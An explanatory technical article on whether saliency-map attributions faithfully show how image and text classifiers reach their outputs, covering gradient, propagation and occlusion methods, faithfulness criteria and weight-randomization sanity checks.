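# Do saliency maps show how a neural network reasons, and does preserving them preserve the reasoning?

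## What is a heatmap explanation, and when is it faithful?

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a picture that scores each part of an input by how much it supposedly mattered to a neural network's output. Researchers usually lay it over the original photograph, with warm colours for high scores, and read it as an explanation of what the network did. The score for one pixel, region or word is called an attribution, as is the process of assigning these scores. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions over the past decade or so. Most people use heatmaps to inspect a finished model. A smaller group uses them during training, forcing a network to keep its old heatmaps while it learns new things, in the hope that it will also keep its old reasoning.

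A classifier correctly labeled a photograph of a woodpecker as a northern flicker. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, computed a heatmap for this prediction, and the bright region fell on the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe. This looks reassuring because the label is right and the bright region is on the bird rather than the scenery.

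It is less clear what anyone may conclude from the heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of the eye and stripe mattered, or how much either mattered compared with the feathers. When they split the heatmap up by the network's internal channels, the dotted texture of the plumage came out as the most relevant feature, though this finer analysis is also an attribution method and needs checking like any other. They also found that heatmaps for bird photographs almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird, so we can learn little from a highlighted head about why the network chose this species over another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a starker example, in which heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in the same photograph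 of a dog are essentially the same.

Researchers often draw the stronger conclusion anyway. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto land or water scenes from another. According to *ExMap* (2024), the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the images, so a network can get most labels right from the scenery alone. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the class. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) proposes a training method to correct this reliance on the background, and offers heatmaps as visual evidence that it works. With the new method, the heatmaps cover the bird's body, head, wings and tail, while those of an ordinarily trained network spread over the background.

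That inference assumes that a classifier relies on the bird when its heatmap highlights the bird. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) compared how well heatmaps covered the bird with how accurate classifiers were on Waterbirds. On test images with swapped backgrounds, where relying on the background should reduce accuracy most, coverage accounted for about 8% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.08). On images with the usual backgrounds, it accounted for 0.4%. This doesn't prove the heatmaps wrong, because accuracy depends on many things, but it does mean that a heatmap highlighting the bird is a poor guide to whether a classifier will stay accurate on new backgrounds.

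### The machinery

An image classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), an attribution method typically explains the score of one chosen class. This class need not be the one with the highest score, so one can produce a heatmap for the class "flute" from a photo of a dog.

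Many methods start from a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel, or one number inside the network, changes slightly. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, slide small learned filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced *Grad-CAM*, which builds a heatmap by adding up a layer's feature maps, each weighted by its average gradient. The last convolutional grid in the networks they used was only 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmap is coarse.

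Language models and many newer image models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into positions (pieces of text, or patches of an image) and lets each position draw information from others. For every position the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. An attention layer takes the dot product of each query with the keys, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the operation as

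Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Without the division by √d_k, large dot products would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. The numbers that come out of the softmax are the attention weights.

Incremental learning, or continual learning, means training one network on new classes or tasks in sequence, with little or no access to the old data. A network trained only on the new classes loses its accuracy on the old ones, which is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting. One common remedy is distillation, in which a frozen copy of the earlier network serves as the teacher, and training penalises the new version, the student, when its outputs differ from the teacher's.

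Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning without Memorizing*, added a penalty when the student's heatmaps differed from the teacher's. They argued that ordinary distillation conveys which old classes a new image resembles, while heatmaps show why. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, stored heatmaps for a small set of old examples and trained the network to keep reproducing them. They say this encourages the model to remember its "original reasoning". Whether it does depends on how much of that reasoning a heatmap contains.

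### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two and gave an imaginary example. Suppose a language system displays a heatmap over its input, highlighting random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will soon trust the heatmaps that highlight content words and distrust the others. They will make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

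So an explanation can be useful but unfaithful, and human approval doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against human-made answer keys, because these record what a model ought to use, and a method should be able to explain the model's mistakes too. If the bird classifier really relies on the background, a faithful heatmap will highlight the water, even though that looks wrong to people.

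Selvaraju and colleagues drew a similar distinction between faithfulness and interpretability in their Grad-CAM paper. They define faithfulness as a visualization's ability to accurately explain the function that the model learned. They expect a trade-off between the two, because a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could take in. To measure faithfulness, they masked patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the patches that changed it most were also the brightest in the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This is weak agreement, though higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for three other methods.

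Their paper also reports a trust study in which 54 crowd workers compared heatmaps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction. The heatmaps came from a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 on average. The study measured people's judgments, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it provides evidence about plausibility but not faithfulness.

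Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any heatmap compresses a very large computation into one picture, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg think continually producing such counterexamples is unproductive, and would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

### Three claims people read into a heatmap

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, observe that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so judging it requires a definite claim, which attributions do not supply. Highlighted features might be the ones the output depends on, or the ones that suffice to produce it. Imagine a network that could recognise the flicker from its head alone or from its spotted breast alone. A heatmap that marks only the head does well on a test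 that keeps the head and removes the rest, because the score stays high. It does badly on a test that deletes the head, because the network can still recognise the bird from its breast. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard criteria of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

For heatmaps, three claims are worth keeping apart:

1. The heatmap depends on this model. A network that had learned something else would have given a different picture.
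2. The heatmap marks the inputs that the output depends on.
3. The heatmap shows how the network computed the output.

A heatmap's dependence on the model needs to be checked, because a simple filter that traces outlines can also produce a clear picture of a bird without using any network, and Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges. The natural test is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the heatmap changes. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the network in some way, which is a minimal requirement for faithfulness.

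Most people take a faithful heatmap to be one that marks the right inputs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets a strict standard in which an explanation should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Researchers gather evidence on this by deleting or restoring highlighted pixels, or by studying networks they deliberately made dependent on particular inputs. Heatmaps have had successes here. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which raised the suspicion that it was relying on gender. In the image search results that supplied the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the classifier, test accuracy rose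 from 82% to 90%, which supported the suspicion.

Even this claim is incomplete, because "depends on" needs a point of comparison. A method may compare a region's actual content with black pixels, a blur or an average image, and the results can differ. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They add that most attributions, including all gradient-based ones, do not measure what would happen if someone intervened on a feature in the world.

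The claim that a heatmap shows how the network computed its output is much stronger. Rudin objects that knowing which parts of an image a network uses does not tell us what it does with them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a classifier that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with stored examples. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match to a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. An ordinary heatmap could show that the head mattered, but not the comparison that the classifier used to tell the two species apart.

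Experiments can also separate claims about inputs from claims about computation. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call the two properties output faithfulness and internal faithfulness. They tuned heatmaps to score as high as possible on a test that restores pixels to a blank image, starting with those brightest in the heatmap, and tracks the network's confidence. When they then switched off the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the intact photograph, 79% to 82% of the test score remained. The highlighted pixels controlled the output, but largely through internal features other than the ones behind the original prediction. Because these heatmaps were optimised for the test, the result does not show that ordinary heatmaps fail as badly, but it does show that a test on inputs and outputs cannot settle a claim about the steps in between.

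Much of the literature blurs this distinction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most work defines faithfulness either informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or through particular tests such as perturbing the input. The informal definition concerns the model's computation, but perturbation tests measure only how changes to the input affect the output. Incremental-learning researchers who preserve heatmaps in order to preserve reasoning need the claim about computation, and evidence for either of the weaker claims does not establish it.

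### Two meanings of "attention"

The word "attention" makes it easier to mistake a heatmap for part of the network's computation. A transformer does use attention weights in its computation. It multiplies its value vectors by them, so changing the weights generally changes the output. Dhar and colleagues use "attention map" to mean a Grad-CAM heatmap of a convolutional network, which need not contain any attention layers. A researcher calculates that heatmap from the network's activations and gradients, and the network doesn't use it to make its prediction.

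The looser usage is still in use. In *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) describe networks that stay accurate over successive tasks while their attention shifts from a bird's beak to the foliage behind it. They observe explanation drift, a change in the heatmaps for old examples. Calling this a shift of attention assumes that the heatmaps are faithful.

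Both meanings of "attention" apply to *D3Former* (2022), an incremental learner built on a transformer. The "attention response" it preserves is a Grad-CAM heatmap taken from the last stage of the network, not the transformer's attention weights, although a training penalty could preserve those instead.

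## How is a heatmap computed?

There are three main ways to turn a class score f(x), where x is the input, into a number for every pixel or region. Some methods measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Others pass the score backwards through the layers by a fixed rule until it reaches the pixels. A third group covers up parts of the image and runs the network again.

The differences are easiest to see on a function small enough to work by hand. Take f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and is flat from there on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) writes this function as a tiny network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 2 the output is 1, and the question is how much of that output to attribute to x.

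### Gradients

The simplest heatmap is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated the class score as roughly linear close to the photograph, and took each pixel's slope as its importance. A colour pixel has three values and so three slopes, of which they kept the largest in absolute size:

Mᵢⱼ = max over colour channels c of |∂f/∂xᵢⱼ,c|

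The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Computing the heatmap takes only a single backward pass through the network. But taking absolute values removes the sign, so a pixel that counts against the class looks just as bright as one that counts for it.

At x = 2, the slope of min(x, 1) is 0, because moving from 2 to 2.01 doesn't change the output. Yet x is the only input, and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation. Sarpong and Commey give a smoother example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where going from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993 but the slope at 1 is only 0.034.

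The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, but most people want to know how much each input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The second has the larger gradient, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 will come from the first.

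The method called gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It recovers the $105,000 and the $10,000 exactly, as it does the contributions in any linear model. It doesn't fix saturation, because for min(x, 1) at x = 2 it gives 2 × 0 = 0. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. This removes much of the speckle in gradient heatmaps, but someone has to decide how much noise to add.

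### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by taking the slope all the way from a baseline x′ to the input. The baseline represents the absence of any signal, and for photographs it is often a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients fades the image in from the baseline, averages the slope of the output with respect to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½ and x changes by 2, so x gets an attribution of 1.

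The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the right total, and using more steps if they don't.

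The result depends on the baseline. If we start from 0.5 instead of 0, x gets 0.5. If we start from 1, x gets 0, because the output is the same at the baseline and the input. Each answer correctly divides up the change in output from its own baseline, but a heatmap doesn't show which baseline was used.

This can be misleading with photographs. A pixel that already equals the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. So with a black baseline, the heatmap cannot highlight the black pixels in the flicker's eye, however much the network relies on them. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. They noted that random noise would also qualify, but that black may give cleaner pictures. Other researchers use many training images as baselines, one at a time, and average the results. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that switching from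 a zero baseline to the average image can change the sign of most attributions.

### Rules for passing the score backwards

Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU lets the signal back through only if it was on during the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the condition that the returning signal must itself be positive. If xˡ is the value entering the ReLU and Rˡ⁺¹ the signal coming back to it, the rule is

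Rˡ = Rˡ⁺¹ if xˡ > 0 and Rˡ⁺¹ > 0, and otherwise Rˡ = 0

Guided backpropagation produces strikingly sharp pictures, but the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out. For example, the networks 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both compute min(x, 1) for x ≥ 0, so both have a slope of 0 at x = 2. In the second network, that slope is the sum of +1 and −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 and returns 1, while for the first network it returns 0. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical. It also does badly in tests where researchers scramble a network's weights.

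Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the score as a fixed quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total "relevance" R to stay the same from one layer to the next:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾

This is the conservation rule. It isn't enough by itself, because many ways of sharing satisfy it, including some silly ones. Sharing by absolute size, for example, would give every pixel the same sign as the score, as if nothing in the image ever counted against the class. The usual choice is to pay each neuron in proportion to what it contributed. If neuron i sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, whose total input is zⱼ, then i receives

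Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero. A second version, the αβ-rule, shares out positive and negative contributions separately, so that the user can decide how much weight each gets.

Each neuron also has a bias, a constant that it adds to its inputs, and the bias takes a share of the relevance. Ignoring ε, neuron j passes on only Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU is off and the bias supplies the whole output of 1. The bias therefore receives all the relevance and x gets 0, the same as with gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided ε is negligible. Sarpong and Commey state the result only for networks without biases. The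 discrepancy depends on whether zⱼ includes the bias, which a reader can't tell from a heatmap.

Ancona and colleagues show that LRP has an unstated baseline of zero, because at each ReLU it in effect uses the average slope between zero and the current value. Bach and colleagues stress that LRP needs no second image for comparison. A related method, DeepLIFT, makes the reference explicit by running the network on a baseline image and sharing out the differences in activation. In most of Ancona and colleagues' tests, DeepLIFT closely approximated integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation.

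LRP and DeepLIFT attributions depend on how a network is implemented as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for every input, and each method produced different attributions for the two. Integrated gradients are always the same for two such networks, because they use only the slopes of the overall function. Whether that is an advantage depends on the purpose, since someone interested in a network's internal steps might want different computations to produce different heatmaps.

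### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops partway down. It assigns scores to the cells of a convolutional layer instead of to pixels, in five steps:

1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps A¹, A², … of one convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score yᶜ, before the conversion to probabilities, with respect to every cell of every feature map: ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Average these gradients over the Z positions in each map, which gives one weight per map: αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
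4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative totals to zero: Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜAᵏ).
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image, blending smoothly between cells.

ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in research, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. The heatmap therefore consists of 49 numbers, each stretched over a square of about 32 by 32 pixels, and this enlargement produces the smooth blobs people see. Each cell in the last layer can also draw on a much larger part of the photograph than the square it covers, so a bright cell over the bird's head doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from the head.

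ResNet-18 averages each final feature map over its positions and then takes a weighted sum to get the class score. Every cell in a map therefore has the same gradient, so the averaging in step 3 loses nothing. Before the ReLU in step 4, the 49 numbers add up to the class score exactly, apart from the bias. Grad-CAM here gives the same result as an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), up to a constant factor. The heatmap therefore accurately divides the score among the cells of the last layer, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers produced the values in those cells. In networks where the gradient varies from place to place, averaging can put the highlight in the wrong spot. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by skipping the average.

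Step 4 also discards much other information. It sums over 512 maps, so a cell where one feature contributes +3 and another −3 looks the same as an empty cell. The ReLU then removes all net evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that without it the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the desired object. They also found that heatmaps from earlier layers separated the classes less well. To recover fine detail, they multiplied the enlarged heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, is the sharpened variant from their trust study.

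### Covering up parts of the input

Occlusion is the most direct approach. Replace a patch p of the image with something neutral and record how far the score falls:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* introduced the occlusion test for image classifiers in 2013 to find which parts of a scene affect the classification. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, replacing the input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, but the plain gradient gives 0. These results don't conflict, because occlusion and integrated gradients compare the input with 0, while the gradient compares it with its immediate neighbours.

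Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals, and its numbers are easy to interpret. It is slow, though, because every patch requires another run. The heatmap also depends on the size of the patches. Ancona and colleagues found that the heatmap for one photograph focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. A more serious problem is that occlusion can miss features that are redundant. Suppose the network can recognise the flicker from its head or its breast alone, and gives a score of 1 whenever either is visible. Covering one of them doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both zero.

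RISE covers many places at once. *RISE* (2018) proposed running the network on a large number of randomly masked copies of the image and averaging the results. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), each mask starts as a coarse grid whose cells drop out at random, which the program then enlarges to the size of the image and shifts slightly. Multiplying the image by the mask M dims the dropped areas. The score for pixel i is

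aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) · Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

where E denotes an average over masks and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. If we ignore the soft edges of the masks, this is the network's average output when pixel i is visible. It is a level and not a difference, so a pixel that makes no difference gets the overall average instead of zero. Only the contrast between pixels means anything.

SHAP comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and borrows a solution from game theory to the problem of dividing a payoff among players. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order, with each credited for the change in the score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all orders:

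φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in S are present. With a single feature and baseline 0, the attribution for min(x, 1) is again 1. In the flicker example, whichever of the head and breast is added first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half the orderings, so each gets ½, which seems fairer than the 0 that occlusion gives both.

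Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features takes 2ᵈ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the groups of features and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. It is a special case of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP doesn't specify how to represent an absent feature. One can substitute a baseline value, average over values from the data, or average only over values that are plausible given the remaining features. These choices can lead to different Shapley values for the same prediction.

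### One number per feature

Every method so far gives each feature a single number, which limits what the attributions can express. Ancona and colleagues proved that with gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion, the attributions for every group of features add up to the change in score when the whole group is removed only if the model behaves linearly. When features work together, whoever designs the method has to decide how to split their joint effect.

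Three attribution methods give different answers for min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both baselines at zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, because it sets the output along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at zero unless both are raised. Occlusion gives each feature 1, so the credit adds up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who raised the comparison with Shapley values, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

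The difference appears in real networks. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, starting with those that each method ranked highest. Deleting pixels in occlusion's order lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, integrated gradients' order lowered it more. Occlusion was better at finding pixels that matter individually, while integrated gradients was better at finding pixels that matter together.

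Turning the numbers into a picture usually loses their scale as well. Bach and colleagues, for example, divided one of their heatmaps by its largest absolute value before colouring it. After this step, a heatmap of weak evidence looks as vivid as one of strong evidence, and the picture no longer shows whether the score was high or low.

| Method | min(x, 1) at x = 2 | What it discards | Choice it hides |
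|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Sign, if absolute; effects of larger changes | How to merge colour channels |
| Gradient times input | 0 | Effects of larger changes; features with value zero | What counts as zero |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | Which effects were joint | Baseline and path |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 or 1, depending on how the network is built | Negative signals; any fixed relation to the score | The blocking rule |
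| LRP (ε-rule) | 0 | The share absorbed by biases and ε | Rule for each layer |
| Grad-CAM | Does not apply (no feature maps) | Net negative evidence; fine position; which features cancelled | Layer |
| Occlusion | 1 | Redundant evidence | Patch size and filling |
| RISE | 1 | A meaningful zero point | Mask grid and filling |
| SHAP | 1 | Which effects were joint | Meaning of "absent" |

### The current picture

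Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy classifies methods by five hidden choices of this kind: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from baseline to input, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to conserve when working back through the network. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, such disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods made the same choices.

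The older methods are still widely used. Sarpong and Commey describe integrated gradients as the most widely used path-based method, and KernelSHAP as the default when a researcher can see only a model's outputs. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) propose replacing each feature's single number with a curve showing its effect across its whole range, and they still compare their method with KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, covers RISE, which suits detectors because it works on any vision model. For transformers, Sarpong and Commey name two standard methods. One is a version of LRP adapted to attention layers. The other, attention rollout, averages each layer's matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers.

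Grad-CAM remains a standard choice for convolutional networks and has several variants. Score-CAM, for example, uses no gradients and weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when that map is used to mask the image. Grad-CAM also suits incremental-learning methods that preserve heatmaps. It takes little enough compute to run at every training step, and because the heatmap is a differentiable function of the network's weights, training can adjust those weights to bring the heatmap closer to a target.

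## Does the heatmap change when the network is scrambled?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests of whether a heatmap depends on the network at all. Each test changes what the network has learned, computes a new heatmap for the same image, and compares it with the original.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down, until none remain, and produces a new heatmap at every step. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3 in 17 steps. Inception v3 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

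The second test uses a network trained on digits with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, and this one passed 95% accuracy on them while doing no better than chance on new ones. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned about the digit zero, this network's heatmap should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

The researchers compared heatmaps using several measures. Rank correlation shows whether two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding patches, and equals 1 for identical pictures. Another measure compares the directions of edges.

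Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from it. In one example, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same heatmap for an X-ray whether the network had been trained to estimate children's bone age or had random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues found that such pictures look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without a neural network. They attributed part of the resemblance to the convolutional design. In a network with a single small filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a flat patch of sky and changes at an outline, so outlines appear even if the filter is random.

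The original results somewhat overstated the failure. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) repeated the first test and confirmed a bug in the earlier code. The bug had kept the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the scrambling reached the early layers. But the paper still found that guided backpropagation gave the same heatmap after the last layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, was scrambled. The last layer turns the network's features into class scores, so a method that ignores it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

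### Why some methods fail

Guided backpropagation mostly redraws the input, according to Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They began with a network that has one layer of random filters w₁, w₂, … followed by a ReLU, and random weights V₁, V₂, … that connect the filters to the class score. For an image patch y, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded to the patch:

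heatmap at y ∝ Σᵢ h(Vᵢ) · wᵢ, over all i with wᵢ · y > 0

For the plain gradient, h(V) is V. The weights are as often negative as positive, so the sum is random noise. Guided backpropagation replaces negative values with zero, so h(V) = max(V, 0) and the filters no longer cancel. The result is an average of the filters that point roughly the same way as y, and that average points in the direction of y. The heatmap therefore reproduces the patch, regardless of which class's weights the calculation started from.

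This works in convolutional networks because their filters cover small patches. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels, a close copy needs at most about a thousand filters. In a random network without local filters, even 4,096 hidden units produced only noise.

Guided backpropagation produces a clean outline of the object because trained filters respond to edges and other particular patterns, and patches without those patterns drop out of the heatmap. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and randomised the layers above them, the guided backpropagation heatmap hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient heatmap changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same.

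Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail for another reason. With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ-rule passes back only positive contributions, so every layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, so it turns every starting vector into nearly a multiple of the same vector.

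A toy case with two neurons per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. After three layers, the left-right split is 52 to 48 if all the relevance started on the left, and 48 to 52 if it all started on the right. The class we asked about determines only the starting point, which makes no visible difference a few layers later.

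In VGG-16, this rule gave nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph. Sixt and colleagues also compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class in 200 ImageNet photographs. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods with this problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The researchers suggest that few people had noticed because standard datasets mostly show one object per image, and a heatmap that highlights the only object looks right for any class.

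Only some LRP rules have this problem. The basic ε-rule, which behaves like gradient times input, does not. DeepLIFT also passed because its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it failed when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction. Grad-CAM avoids the problem because its gradients come straight through the output layers, so scrambling those layers changes the heatmap immediately.

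Integrated gradients is harder to judge because two measures of similarity gave different results. After scrambling, its heatmaps of photographs still looked much like the originals and kept a fairly high SSIM, but their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) attributes the resemblance to the method's final step, which multiplies by the difference between the image and a baseline. If noise is multiplied by a picture of a bird, the result still looks like a bird. Without this step, the SSIM for an Inception network fell by almost half, and the heatmaps looked random after a few layers were scrambled. When a network was trained on digits with shuffled labels, the heatmaps showed the shape of the digit only if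 the multiplication was included.

Results differed for text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues scrambled BERT, a transformer they had trained to recognise positive film reviews, the typical similarity between the old and new attributions was near zero, with or without the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's attribution is a sum over that list, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel and the input's shape is lost.

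### Is it a fair test?

The tests assume that a trained network and a random one should give different heatmaps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that this depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so random filters will respond to the digit, and a correct heatmap for a trained network should highlight it too. The two heatmaps may then look alike because of the images rather than a fault in the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the network learns and which images researchers test it on.

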